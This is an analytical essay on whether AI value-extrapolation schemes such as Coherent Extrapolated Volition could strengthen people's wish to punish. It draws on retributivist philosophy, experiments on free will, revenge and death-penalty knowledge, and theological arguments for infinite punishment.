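# How extrapolating human values could strengthen the wish to punish

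## What does it mean to extrapolate a wish to punish?

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want after specified improvements, such as learning more facts or thinking for longer. It comes up in AI safety because several proposals would have a very powerful AI act on people's extrapolated wishes instead of their current ones. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the AI should act on whatever the extrapolated wishes of all humanity agree on. The proposal is usually called CEV.

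Yudkowsky thought extrapolation would bring out the better side of human nature, though he said he was unsure of this. If he was right, vengefulness should fade. But many people want wrongdoers to suffer, and some hold this as a considered principle. Improving such people by their own standards could remove the wish, or it could make them want harsher punishment than they do today.

Few people now treat CEV as a plan for the next AI system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, reserves it for an extremely advanced AI and advises against trying it first. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor. *Position* (2026) also turns to idealized wishes, but objects that CEV still judges correctness by what humanity would want. The idea is still in use, however. According to the wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*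 on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, people often use "CEV" for what the idealized version of any person would want. The question about punishment arises for any scheme that serves idealized preferences, whether one person's or everyone's.

### Wanting suffering for its own sake

People may want a burglar in prison because it might deter other burglars, because it keeps this one off the street, or because it might reform him. These reasons all depend on prison's effects, so they no longer apply if something gentler has the same effects.

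Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their deserved suffering is good or right in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) breaks it into three claims: people who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer proportionate punishment; giving them that punishment is right or good regardless of its other effects; and nobody may be punished without deserving it, or more than they deserve.

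The encyclopedia gives a case that separates this view from its rivals. A judge must sentence a man guilty of rape. Illness has since left him physically unable to commit another violent crime, and he has enough money never to need to steal. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, on condition that he reports regularly to a prison there and poses for the cameras in prison clothes. The public would believe that he was suffering, and nobody would find out the truth. The sentence would still deter others, and the man is no longer a danger, yet many people feel that the sentence would be unjust, and their remaining objection is retributive.

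The words "good or right" cover a disagreement among retributivists. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defined the view by the claim that deserved punishment is intrinsically good; the current wording also includes people who think it is right without thinking it good. In *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, Dahan Katz (2023) argues that many retributivists are in this second group, believing in a duty to punish without claiming that suffering has value. The two versions can differ on how much punishment to seek, because people have reason to produce more of something good but can stop once they have fulfilled a duty.

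Retribution also differs from revenge. The philosopher Robert Nozick, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution needs no particular emotion. So a person who stops being angry may still have a reason to punish. Most people's wishes to punish are vaguer than either idea. The term "punitive commitment" can cover the whole range, from a grudge to a worked-out theory of desert (what a person merits for their actions).

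### Four improvements

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's term, is for B, since that is what he would ask for if he knew. CEV extends this from one missing fact to the whole person. It looks for the wishes people would have after four improvements, which Yudkowsky words as "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". (Further clauses govern how to combine many people's wishes.)

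The diamond case illustrates "knew more". Suppose a woman wants her neighbour jailed for poisoning her dog, but the dog died of a tumour. Once she has seen the vet's report, she has no reason to want the neighbour punished.

"Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and better. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way if given another week. Arbital gives an example about punishment, in which you want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time would change your mind.

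The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" brings people's ideals for themselves into the extrapolation. If a juror enjoys watching defendants squirm but wishes she didn't, her extrapolated self would vote without that enjoyment.

Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" because he did not want the AI to model who each person would become in isolation. The AI has to predict how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them nicer. For example, two villages might end a blood feud after thirty years of sending their children to the same school.

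The wish to punish weakens in each of these examples, but it is easy to write versions in which it doesn't. The vet's report could show that the neighbour chose the poison because it kills slowly. The juror could be ashamed of becoming lenient whenever a defendant cries.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

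Spread is unpredictability. A man's volition about burglars has a lot of spread if he would end up wanting a sentence of either two years or ten, depending on which of two arguments he heard first. Muddle is self-contradiction. A woman's volition is muddled if she would be equally indignant whether the state spared her brother's killer or executed him.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained it, as with the dog. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

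None of these measures accounts for cruelty. A retributivist who has a settled theory, would predictably still hold it in fifty years, and can state it in a paragraph scores well on all three, while someone torn between anger and pity scores badly.

### Fred and Steve

The paper contains one worked example about a wish to harm somebody. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. The AI can look inside Fred's mind and see from its history that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and that his stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred believes, at least in words, that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years, even after he realizes that celestial beings are a local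 myth. So it works out what Fred would want if he had less hatred, and finds that he would repudiate the murder and look back at his earlier self in horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and rates this as a medium-distance result.

This is a rather easy case. Fred's stated reason is containment, but his real motive is hatred. He never claims that Steve deserves to die, so without the hatred he would have no basis for his wish.

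The same steps can lead to punishment if the ideals are different. In this case, Steve has beaten a man to death, and a second Fred has decided to let him off, saying that Steve has learned his lesson. This Fred believes that squeamishness is never a good reason to spare a killer. He hopes to become a man who gives people what they deserve without flinching, and the AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger as he ages, even after he loses the religion that taught it to him. The history of his mind shows that he wants to spare Steve because he cannot bear to see anyone in pain, and that the talk of lessons learned is rationalization. If he were less squeamish, he would reject his leniency and be ashamed of it. The reasoning that took murder out of the first Fred's volition therefore puts punishing Steve into the second Fred's, at the same medium distance.

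The first Fred softened because of his own belief about hatred and his own hope of outgrowing it. Those ideals came from him, and the procedure added the predictions and the rule that his ideals outrank his impulses. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he considers a version of CEV that extrapolates compassion and leaves out hatred. He replies that somebody had to decide that compassion was the positive one, and that the AI should extrapolate that decision too. He says much the same about wisdom, which the AI can learn about only from the person's own judgement of what is wise. The AI is also supposed to check whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition at all, so the first Fred would leave out his hatred and the second would leave out his pity.

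A defender of CEV could answer that the second Fred does not know himself. Arbital describes someone who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart, but who changes his mind when a printout of his emotions shows that he is full of bitterness towards people who wear them. Many unflinching punishers may well be bitter too, and more self-knowledge would help them. But the printout would change the mind only of someone who already thinks that bitterness discredits a motive. A Fred who regards hatred of murderers as fitting would still want to punish them after reading it, and a calm retributivist of Nozick's kind has no hatred for it to reveal.

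There is little evidence about how many people resemble the second Fred. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the mindset behind modern mass atrocities, describes fanatics who count compassion as weakness and violence as virtue, though whether extrapolation would change them is a separate question. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, one of the main defenders of retributivism, is a milder case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, he imagines having committed a horrible crime and hopes that he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment. He thinks it condescending to judge other people by a different standard. The person he hopes to be still accepts that wrongdoers should suffer. Yudkowsky, by contrast, suspects that nearly every culture contains a yearning to be kinder. He calls his grounds for this "worthless reasoning", meaning bare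 intuition, though the guess is not an eccentric one.

Most people probably admire both mercy and firmness, and have never had to decide which they would keep. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating a wish to be a better person can increase spread (how unpredictable the result is) when the person has not settled what "better" means, since that one choice may affect many others. We may therefore be unable to predict whether extrapolation would strengthen or weaken these people's wish to punish.

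### Four ways a wish to punish can grow

"More punitive" can mean at least four different things.

- Severity is how much suffering a person wants the wrongdoer to undergo. Someone who wanted a thief to pay a fine comes to want a flogging.
- Duration is how long it should last. Ten years becomes life, or an eternity after death.
- Scope is how many people it should reach. The wish starts with the officer who gave the order, then takes in the soldiers who obeyed and the neighbours who looked away.
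- Firmness is how strongly the wish resists revision. A man who would once have dropped the matter after an apology now thinks apologies irrelevant.

In this report, "intensification" means a rise in any of these. The term does not imply that the change is bad, and a retributivist could regard some intensification as moral progress.

Some people are already near the top of the first three scales before any extrapolation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that looked for respondents who gave three answers. They agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They chose "forever" again when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain. They also said that at least 1% of humanity, roughly 80 million people, deserves this. Between 11 and 14% of respondents in the United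 States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19 and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. However, the survey averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, and agreeing with a survey statement about hell is weaker than wanting someone to create it. As for firmness, the essay describes committed fanatics as people who treat doubt itself as evil.

A commitment can also soften in one respect while it hardens in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Augustine, points out that "an eye for an eye", which now sounds barbaric, was introduced to stop people from inflicting more harm than they had suffered. The rule limited severity, but it plausibly raised firmness too, because an injured family that might have let the matter go now had a principle that set exactly what the other side owed. Firm principle and mild punishment can coexist for a long time.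 Dahan Katz observes that German criminal law is more committed to culpability than American law is, and that the German system is far more moderate. Comparing two countries reveals little about causes, but it is some evidence against assuming that a firmer belief in desert brings harsher sentences. Punishment can also become less severe but longer. A campaigner against executions who settles for life without parole has asked for less severity and, in most cases, many more years of punishment. An extrapolated Fred might likewise want less pain for Steve than he wants today, spread over a longer time, and be much harder to talk out of it.

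## What do more knowledge and longer thought do to a wish to punish?

Nobody can run Yudkowsky's extrapolation on a real person, but psychologists and criminologists have tried small versions of its first two improvements, more knowledge and longer thought. They taught people facts that bear on punishment, or gave them time to think about someone who had wronged them, and then measured how much punishment they wanted. Many of these researchers were looking for a weaker wish to punish, and some found it.

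### Learning that behaviour has causes

The most ambitious argument that more knowledge would soften the wish to punish concerns free will. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, distinguish useful from retributive reasons for punishing. Punishing a thief to deter other thieves makes sense even if he couldn't have acted otherwise, because it still deters them. But to hold that he deserves to suffer, they argue, people have to assume a demanding kind of free will, in which he could have acted differently with the same brain and the same past. In their view, neuroscience makes that assumption hard to keep, so people who absorb it should stop feeling that anyone deserves to suffer and should want only the punishments that do some good.

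Greene and Cohen's best-known example is a man called Mr. Puppet. Scientists chose his genes and arranged his upbringing so that he would become a criminal, and he commits a murder. Most people feel that he is not fully to blame. But an ordinary murderer did not choose his genes or upbringing either, and the only difference is that nobody planned them. According to the Pomona College course notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Greene and Cohen use the case to argue that we tacitly believe nobody can be responsible for an act that earlier causes fully determined, a view called incompatibilism.

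A retributivist has a fairly good reply. Mr. Puppet's story contains scientists who are obviously to blame, and they may be drawing the blame away from him. Someone who blames people for what they do willingly, whatever made them willing, can accept every finding in neuroscience and still think that murderers deserve to suffer. This outlook may be common. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if determinism is true, is more widespread among the public than philosophers and psychologists had assumed. Greene and Cohen's argument should therefore weaken Fred's wish to punish if his idea of desert depends on uncaused choice, but not if he is a compatibilist.

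Greene and Cohen expect people's views to change because vivid illustrations from brain science help them appreciate old arguments about free will, not because of "crucial new facts." In Yudkowsky's terms, this softening would come more from thinking longer than from knowing more.

### Free will in the laboratory

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, ran four studies to test whether the argument persuades people. In a survey of 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will also gave retribution more weight as a reason to punish criminals. Someone one standard deviation higher in belief was about 0.24 standard deviations higher in support for retribution. That figure fell to 0.16 after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, religion and politics, and social conservatism predicted retributive views about twice as strongly as belief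 in free will did. Belief in free will had no detectable link with support for punishment that benefits society, which fits the theory.

A survey cannot show what causes what, so the researchers next tried to change people's beliefs. They gave 46 students one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, one rejecting free will and the other unrelated to it. All then read about a man who had beaten someone to death. He would spend two years in a treatment programme that almost always works, and the prosecution and defence agreed that he would not reoffend and that holding him any longer would deter nobody. Students who had read the passage rejecting free will recommended about five years in prison after the treatment, and the others about ten. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations on the study's seven-point scale.

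The ten-year recommendation is as interesting as the difference between the groups, because the story had removed every practical reason for keeping the man in prison. Even the students who had just read Crick recommended five years. Some of the students may have privately doubted the treatment, though none said so.

The effects were smaller in the other two studies. In one, eighty-eight students read either popular articles on neuroscience, which never mentioned free will, or articles on nuclear power and headache remedies. The neuroscience group recommended sentences 0.45 standard deviations lighter, but still rated the killer's blame at 5.5 out of 7, against 6.0 in the comparison group. The other study followed students through a ten-week neuroscience course, and their average recommendation fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on the same seven-point scale. The average also fell among students on a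 geography course, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two falls was well within chance. Students who thought they had learned more about the brain softened more, but grades did not predict who softened.

Later work casts doubt on these findings. Genschow and colleagues list several failed replications, including one in which Monroe and colleagues (2017) found that weakening belief in free will affected neither blame nor punishment. Their meta-analysis, co-written by Jonathan Schooler, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading attacks on free will lowered people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, it fell by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07. Larger experiments tended to find no effect, and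 when Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate dropped to zero, though they warn that the correction is unreliable with so few experiments.

A result near zero is roughly what we should expect even if Greene and Cohen are right. The reading material shifted belief by 0.29 standard deviations, and in the 2014 survey each standard deviation of belief was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation difference in support for retribution. If the belief causes the support, and sentences change in step with it, the expected effect is 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The interval from the nine experiments is too wide to distinguish this from zero. By the same arithmetic, an effect of 0.82 looks far too large to be typical.

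CEV would ask what Fred would want if he fully understood the causes of behaviour, not what he wants ten minutes after reading an article. Suppose that understanding lowered his belief in free will by three standard deviations. At the same rate, his support for retribution would fall by about 0.7 standard deviations. That would be a real softening, but it would leave a committed retributivist fairly retributive. This is a rough guess from one correlation, and a compatibilist's support might not fall at all.

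### Does revenge feel as good as people expect?

Some people want revenge because they think it will make them feel better. If they are wrong, they would drop the wish once they knew, as in the case of Fred's diamond.

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, had students play an investment game in groups of four. The group did best if all four invested, but each player could earn more by holding back and profiting from the others' investments. A computer secretly played each student's three partners. One of these partners urged everybody to cooperate, then held back for the rest of the game and finished with more than twice what the participants earned. Some participants could then pay five cents for every fifteen cents they wanted to fine her, and 14 out of 15 did.

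The students who could punish the free rider averaged 3.52 on a seven-point mood scale, while students who never had the option averaged 4.79. A third group, who only imagined being able to punish her, predicted 4.53. Ten minutes later, the punishers were still thinking about her more than the others were. Yet every punisher said they would have felt worse without the chance to punish her.

This looks like a good case for softening, but the finding is disputed. *Sweet or Bitter?*, a meta-analysis by Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik of 98 samples with 14,238 participants, found a weak link between revenge and positive feelings (a correlation of 0.19) and no reliable link with negative ones. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment with a result in between, in which people generally felt bad after punishing someone, but taking revenge on a wrongdoer gave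 them some pleasure that partly offset this. So a vengeful person who learned all the facts might find that he had overestimated how good revenge would feel but was right to expect some pleasure from it.

Fred might also learn how to make revenge more satisfying. The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge generally has a low chance of satisfying anyone, but his experiments suggest that it does satisfy when the offender understands why it was taken. Fred could see this as a reason to give up on revenge or to make sure that Steve understands.

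The effect of punishment on mood also depends on who does the punishing. In a further experiment by Carlsmith and colleagues, with 75 students, some only watched another player fine the free rider. Their mood did not differ by more than chance from that of students who saw no punishment (4.33 against 4.58), while those who punished her themselves were in a worse mood, at 3.74. Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik likewise found that revenge was not pleasant to observe. An AI acting on people's extrapolated wishes would presumably carry out any punishment itself, so the people who wanted it would at most watch. If both findings hold, delegated punishment would change Fred's mood little, so his mood would give him no strong reason to want it or to refuse it.

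Knowing how revenge feels also does not undermine the views of someone who wants punishment because wrongdoers deserve it. A juror who votes to convict, for example, does not expect to enjoy it. Carlsmith and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say the wish for just deserts dominates when people judge a wrong done to somebody else, while victims may also be trying to repair their own mood. Knowing how revenge feels should therefore weaken the wish for revenge more than the wish for retribution.

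### Justice Marshall's informed citizens

The closest thing to a real test of "knew more" began in an American court. In *Furman v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment as cruel and unusual. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who was in the majority, asked a question very like Yudkowsky's in his separate opinion (Marshall, 1972). He wanted to know what Americans would think of the death penalty in light of all the available information, not what they would say in a poll. He believed most would reject it, but he made an exception for people who supported it as retribution.

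Researchers turned this into testable predictions. Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* lists three: people who know more about capital punishment support it less; giving people information about it turns them against it; and information has no effect on people who support it for retributive reasons. The usual method has been to teach a university course on the death penalty and question the students before and after.

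Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, reported at least qualified support for Marshall. As he predicted, their students knew little about the death penalty at the start, and learning more changed their support very little where it rested on retribution.

A later study, *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion: The Marshall Hypotheses Revisited*, compared students in a death-penalty class with students in another criminal justice class, at the beginning and end of a semester. Death penalty supporters who scored high on an index of retribution did not change their minds. The study counts this as strong support for Marshall's exception. That seems too generous, because supporters who scored low on the index did not change their minds either, so the result does not show that retributivists are harder to persuade than other supporters.

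*Can Information Change Public Opinion?* found that students' attitudes tended to shift against the death penalty as they learned about it, and that the retributivists among them were no more resistant than anyone else. Of these three tests, then, one fits Marshall's exception reasonably well, one is uninformative about it and this one goes against it, so the evidence for the exception is weaker than its reputation suggests.

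A lecturer also chooses what students read, and most readings about the death penalty argue for a position. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, designed their test without presupposing an objective set of facts, and were as interested in how information affects opponents of the penalty as supporters. An idealized Fred would not depend on a lecturer's selection. He would know how often courts convict innocent people, and also exactly what each murderer did and how long it took. Knowing these details of the murders could easily make him harsher, and a course on the penalty is a poor guide to that effect.

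Robert Bohm and Brenda Vogel traced students from death-penalty classes more than ten years later and reported that their opinions had tended to drift back towards where they began. The students may have drifted because they forgot what they had learned, in which case an idealized person who forgets nothing would keep the softer view. Or they may have remembered the facts but gone back to caring about what they had always cared about. In that case, their change of mind during the semester was the aberration, and an AI predicting their settled view should predict the drift as well.

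### What the facts leave behind

The mechanism behind Marshall's exception is plausible, though the evidence for it is thin. Suppose a woman supports the death penalty because she thinks it deters murderers, costs less than keeping them in prison, and is what they deserve. A course persuades her that it does not deter and that it costs more. If she needed all three reasons, she changes her mind. If thinking that murderers deserve to die was enough on its own, she supports executions as much as before, but now only because she thinks they are deserved.

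Her wish to punish is no more severe than before, but it is probably firmer. Before the course, a new study of deterrence could have weakened it. Now it doesn't depend on what effects executions have, so anyone who wants to change her mind has to argue about what offenders deserve.

Losing the useful reasons for punishment can also change how long it lasts. Someone who wants a robber in prison for public safety has a reason to release him when he is seventy and walks with a frame. That reason doesn't apply for someone who wants him there because he deserves it, and who will keep him in for as long as desert requires, which may be a shorter time or a much longer one.

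Shariff and colleagues came close to producing this mechanism with a one-page story that removed every useful reason for prison. Even so, students who had heard nothing about free will wanted a ten-year sentence. But there is little sign that people become more retributive to make up for the reasons they have lost. In *The Marshall Hypotheses Revisited*, learning about the death penalty did not change students' retributive positions. This evidence suggests that more knowledge exposes a retributive wish without strengthening it. Whether people then turn that wish into a principle is more a question of consistency than of facts.

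### Thinking for longer

In the 1970s the social psychologist Abraham Tesser argued that thinking about something, even without new information, can push a person's attitude further in the direction it already leans. Sadler and Tesser (1973) had people listen to a supposed partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some listeners then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the partner felt warmer towards the likeable one and more hostile to the unpleasant one than the distracted listeners did.

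Tesser's explanation was that people who think about something call up beliefs that fit their view of it and reinterpret the ones that don't. A juror thinking over her verdict alone might remember the defendant's smirk, and then decide that his apology was tactical. Tesser and Leone (1977) found that thought polarized attitudes more when people had a well-developed set of ideas about the subject, which gives them more beliefs to draw on. Someone who both knew more and thought longer could therefore polarize more than someone who only thought longer. In Tesser's work, the effect was weaker when the object of thought was present, because it is harder to reinterpret a man who is standing in front of you.

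Anger gives people a reason to keep thinking about an offence, which keeps them angry. As Carlsmith and colleagues recount, Brad Bushman (2002) had a fellow student insult participants' essays, then let the participants hit a punching bag. Some pictured the other student while hitting it, and others thought about exercise. Later, in a competitive game, they could punish the student with blasts of loud noise. Hitting the bag did not calm them down, and those who had pictured the student were more aggressive than those who had thought about exercise. The investment game produced a similar loop, though the statistics were borderline. Students who kept thinking about the free rider stayed in a bad mood, which kept them thinking about her.

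A defender of CEV can fairly reply that Yudkowsky's idealized people think better as well as longer, and that brooding over an insult is not better thinking. Michael Sargent's *Less Thought, More Punishment* (2004) supports this reply. Sargent measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and found that people who scored high were less in favour of harsh responses to crime. This seems to be partly because they look for complicated causes of other people's behaviour, the habit Greene and Cohen hope neuroscience will spread. In the 2014 survey by Shariff and colleagues, people with more education were also slightly less retributive.

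However, these correlations come from comparing different people, so they may not predict how extrapolation would change one person. Someone who has enjoyed thinking for forty years probably differs from his neighbour in many other ways, including whom he talks to and how often crime affects him. Giving the neighbour another forty years to think would not necessarily make him the same sort of person.

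The findings may be compatible, because Tesser's and Sargent's subjects were probably thinking about different things. Someone who spends an hour thinking about why a burglar became a burglar will tend to want less punishment, while an hour thinking about how it felt to come home to a broken door will probably make them want more. Both are real thought about the same crime, and both can lead to true conclusions. If a person's view depends on which they think about first, their volition has a lot of spread.

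Nobody knows how either effect behaves over the time spans that CEV would cover. Tesser's participants thought for minutes, the courses ran for weeks or months, and an extrapolation might cover the equivalent of decades. Polarization could level off once a person runs out of supporting thoughts, or it could continue for as long as they keep returning to the subject. The sizes of these effects are therefore nearly useless for predicting what an idealized mind would want. The experiments are a better guide to which reasons depend on which facts, because that doesn't change with the length of the study. For example, a wish for revenge that rests on expected relief will be open to evidence about whether revenge brings relief, both after ten minutes and after fifty years.

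An AI would also have to decide whether people do the extra thinking in their usual way or in the way they wish they thought. Yudkowsky's third improvement favours the way they wish they thought. A man who is tired of brooding over his brother's murder would then brood less, and might well become less eager to punish the killer. Another man might believe he owes it to his brother never to let the matter rest, and be ashamed of the days when he forgets. He would brood more, which could strengthen his wish to punish.

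## How can the demand for consistency turn resentment into a principle?

Most people hold judgements about punishment that conflict with one another, and learning more facts does not always remove the conflict. Depending on how a person resolves it, a grudge can fade or become a theory of what people deserve.

Philosophers call the orderly version of this process reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement clash, he changes whichever he is less sure of, and he repeats this until they all fit together. Yudkowsky's idealized people would presumably do a great deal of this.

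### Two swindlers

Suppose Daniel's mother lost her savings to a man who phoned her pretending to be from her bank. Daniel wants him to suffer, and would want it even if the man returned the money. When Daniel reads about another man who played the same trick on a stranger's mother, he feels that repayment would be enough. He also feels sick when he reads about prisoners locked up alone for months, and thinks it wrong to hurt someone who can no longer do any harm.

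Daniel can't find a principle that covers all three judgements. The two men did the same thing, so if one deserves to suffer, the other does too. And if it is wrong to hurt people who can no longer do harm, then it is wrong to hurt his mother's swindler once he is in prison. The only difference Daniel can find between the men is whose mother was swindled, and he doesn't believe that desert depends on that, so he has to give something up.

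He can level down by deciding that his fury was a lapse, natural in a son but no guide to what the man deserves. Or he can level up by deciding that both men deserve to suffer, that his indifference to the second was a failure to take a stranger's loss seriously, and that his unease about prisoners is a weakness, like a new surgeon's reluctance to cut. Levelling up makes him wish to punish more people, and makes that wish firmer because it no longer depends on his mood. It also removes the unease that was limiting how severely he wanted to punish.

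Daniel would be consistent either way, so consistency alone gives him no reason to prefer one repair. His choice depends on how sure he is of each judgement. Suppose we could give his fury a weight of 5, his indifference 1 and his unease 3. Levelling down would mean giving up the fury, while levelling up would mean giving up the indifference and the unease, which together weigh only 4, so he levels up. If he waits six months and his fury has dropped to 2, he levels down instead. Nobody's confidence can be measured this exactly, though philosophers who build computer models of reflective equilibrium have to assume something similar.

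Rawls wanted people to leave out judgements they made while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain. This rule seems to exclude Daniel's fury, but Daniel was also upset when he read about the prisoners, and if he thinks pity clouds the mind, he could use the rule to exclude his unease too. The rule helps only once he has decided which feelings distort his judgement, and that decision depends on his ideals.

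Daniel could also level up without dismissing his unease. Zaibert (2018), in *Punishment, Values, and Justifications*, argues that deserved suffering can have value, and that forgiving someone can too, even if he hasn't repented. On this view punishment usually taints the person who inflicts it, and even a justified punisher has reason to feel guilt or remorse. Daniel could then believe that both swindlers deserve to suffer and still regard his unease as a correct response to hurting them. This makes levelling up easier, because he doesn't have to abandon that judgement, but it also leaves him with a permanent reason for mercy. Zaibert concedes that it isn't clear when deserved suffering adds value, or how much, so Daniel might resolve all his contradictions and still not know what sentence he wants.

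### Moore's murderers

Michael Moore's essay "The Moral Worth of Retribution" (1987) is the clearest example of careful reflection producing a punitive principle. Moore defends retributivism by arguing that it best fits our judgements about cases. One is the case of Richard Herrin, who beat his former girlfriend, the Yale student Bonnie Garland, to death with a hammer in 1977. In a later essay, Moore borrows a case from Kant, in which a people about to abandon their island must decide what to do with the last murderer in its prison. Punishing him can't deter or protect anyone. Moore expects readers to feel that the murderer should be punished anyway, and thinks the best explanation of this feeling is that culpable wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

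Moore saw that a critic could attribute the reader's feeling to what Nietzsche called ressentiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moore's description of it as "a witches brew" whose ingredients include fear, cruelty, sadism and envy. A principle that only summed up judgements made in that state would not be worth much. So Moore turns to the guilt he hopes he would feel if he had committed the murder himself, whereas R. M. Hare's better-known test has people imagine being on the receiving end of their own principle. A person who feels such guilt isn't envious of the offender or enjoying somebody else's pain, so Nietzsche's suspicion applies much less to it. And if Moore would deserve to suffer for the crime, so would anyone else who committed it, because nothing about him is special.

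That last step is a case of levelling up. It takes someone who is severe towards himself and lenient towards others, and makes him severe towards everybody. He could also remove the inconsistency by becoming more lenient towards himself. A nurse who has given a patient the wrong drug, for example, may feel that she deserves to lose everything, until a friend asks what she would say to a colleague who had made the same mistake. Moore could fairly reply that a murder is not a mistake. But his argument then depends on his imagined guilt being a better guide than his sympathy for other people, and an appeal to equal treatment can't establish that.

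## Can a consistent principle of desert grow without limit?

Suppose Daniel has levelled up, and now believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to the harm they culpably do. He still has to decide how much suffering a given harm deserves. Courts rarely require an exact answer, because even the longest sentence ends when the prisoner dies. An idealized Daniel would have to work out what he thinks people deserve when there is no practical limit on punishment.

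### 800 million years

Daniel might adopt the rule that an offender deserves one year of suffering for every year of life he destroys. A man who murders someone with forty years left to live then deserves forty years, which is harsh but close to some real prison sentences. A political leader who is culpable for 20 million deaths, at forty lost years each, deserves 800 million years. Daniel reaches this figure by applying the same rule to a bigger crime, without becoming any crueller.

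Changing the numbers doesn't help much. At a tenth of the rate, the leader still deserves 80 million years. If he shares the blame equally with a thousand others at the full rate, each of them deserves 800,000 years. To get a penalty of ordinary size, Daniel would have to hold that later victims add almost nothing to what the killer deserves, which would be hard to justify to their families.

Limited lifespans hide this today, since a man who killed one person and a man who killed millions can both serve at most the rest of their lives. Medieval theologians noticed the effect. After Thomas Aquinas died, his followers compiled a Supplement to his *Summa Theologica*, largely from his earlier writings. Its section on hell, *Question 99. God's mercy and justice towards the damned* (on New Advent), treats the end of earthly punishments as incidental, since an exile who lived forever would be exiled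 forever.

Still, 800 million years is finite. Effingham (2024), in *Would God Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?*, remarks that even Vlad the Impaler would have served his sentence after twenty-six million years. A finite wrong earns a finite penalty unless somebody adds another premise, as systematic thinkers did in the traditional defences of hell. They were defending retribution in particular, because, as *The Evolution of Retribution* points out, a very long but finite punishment would deter almost any crime, and on the orthodox view the damned can neither reform nor be reconciled with anyone.

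### An offence against an infinite being

One way to reach an infinite penalty is to treat the offence as infinite. In *Cur Deus Homo*, a dialogue from the end of the eleventh century, Anselm asks his pupil Boso to imagine that God has forbidden him to look in a certain direction. Boso agrees that he should not look even to save the whole of creation, or infinitely many worlds. Anselm infers that the smallest sin creates a debt greater than anything Boso could repay. He was discussing repayment, which he had already said must be proportionate to guilt, and did not use the example to calculate how long anyone should suffer.

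The eighteenth-century New England minister Jonathan Edwards applied this kind of reasoning to punishment in *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. The worse a fault is, the more punishment it deserves.
2. A fault is worse the stronger the obligation it violates.
3. Our obligation to love, honour and obey a being is in proportion to how lovely, honourable and authoritative that being is.
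4. God is infinitely lovely, honourable and authoritative.
5. So any sin against God is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment, which an everlasting punishment provides.

The first premise is ordinary proportionality. Edwards saw that this principle, often thought of as a restraint, also means that no punishment is too terrible if the crime was bad enough. The fourth premise introduces the infinity, which carries over to the penalty only because the second and third premises set no limit on how much worse a fault can become. Edwards compares a small sin to an object that is very thin but infinitely long, so that its total size is infinite. He didn't apply the same reasoning to virtue. In a 1746 work, he held that sin against God is infinitely bad, but that our love of God is not infinitely worthy.

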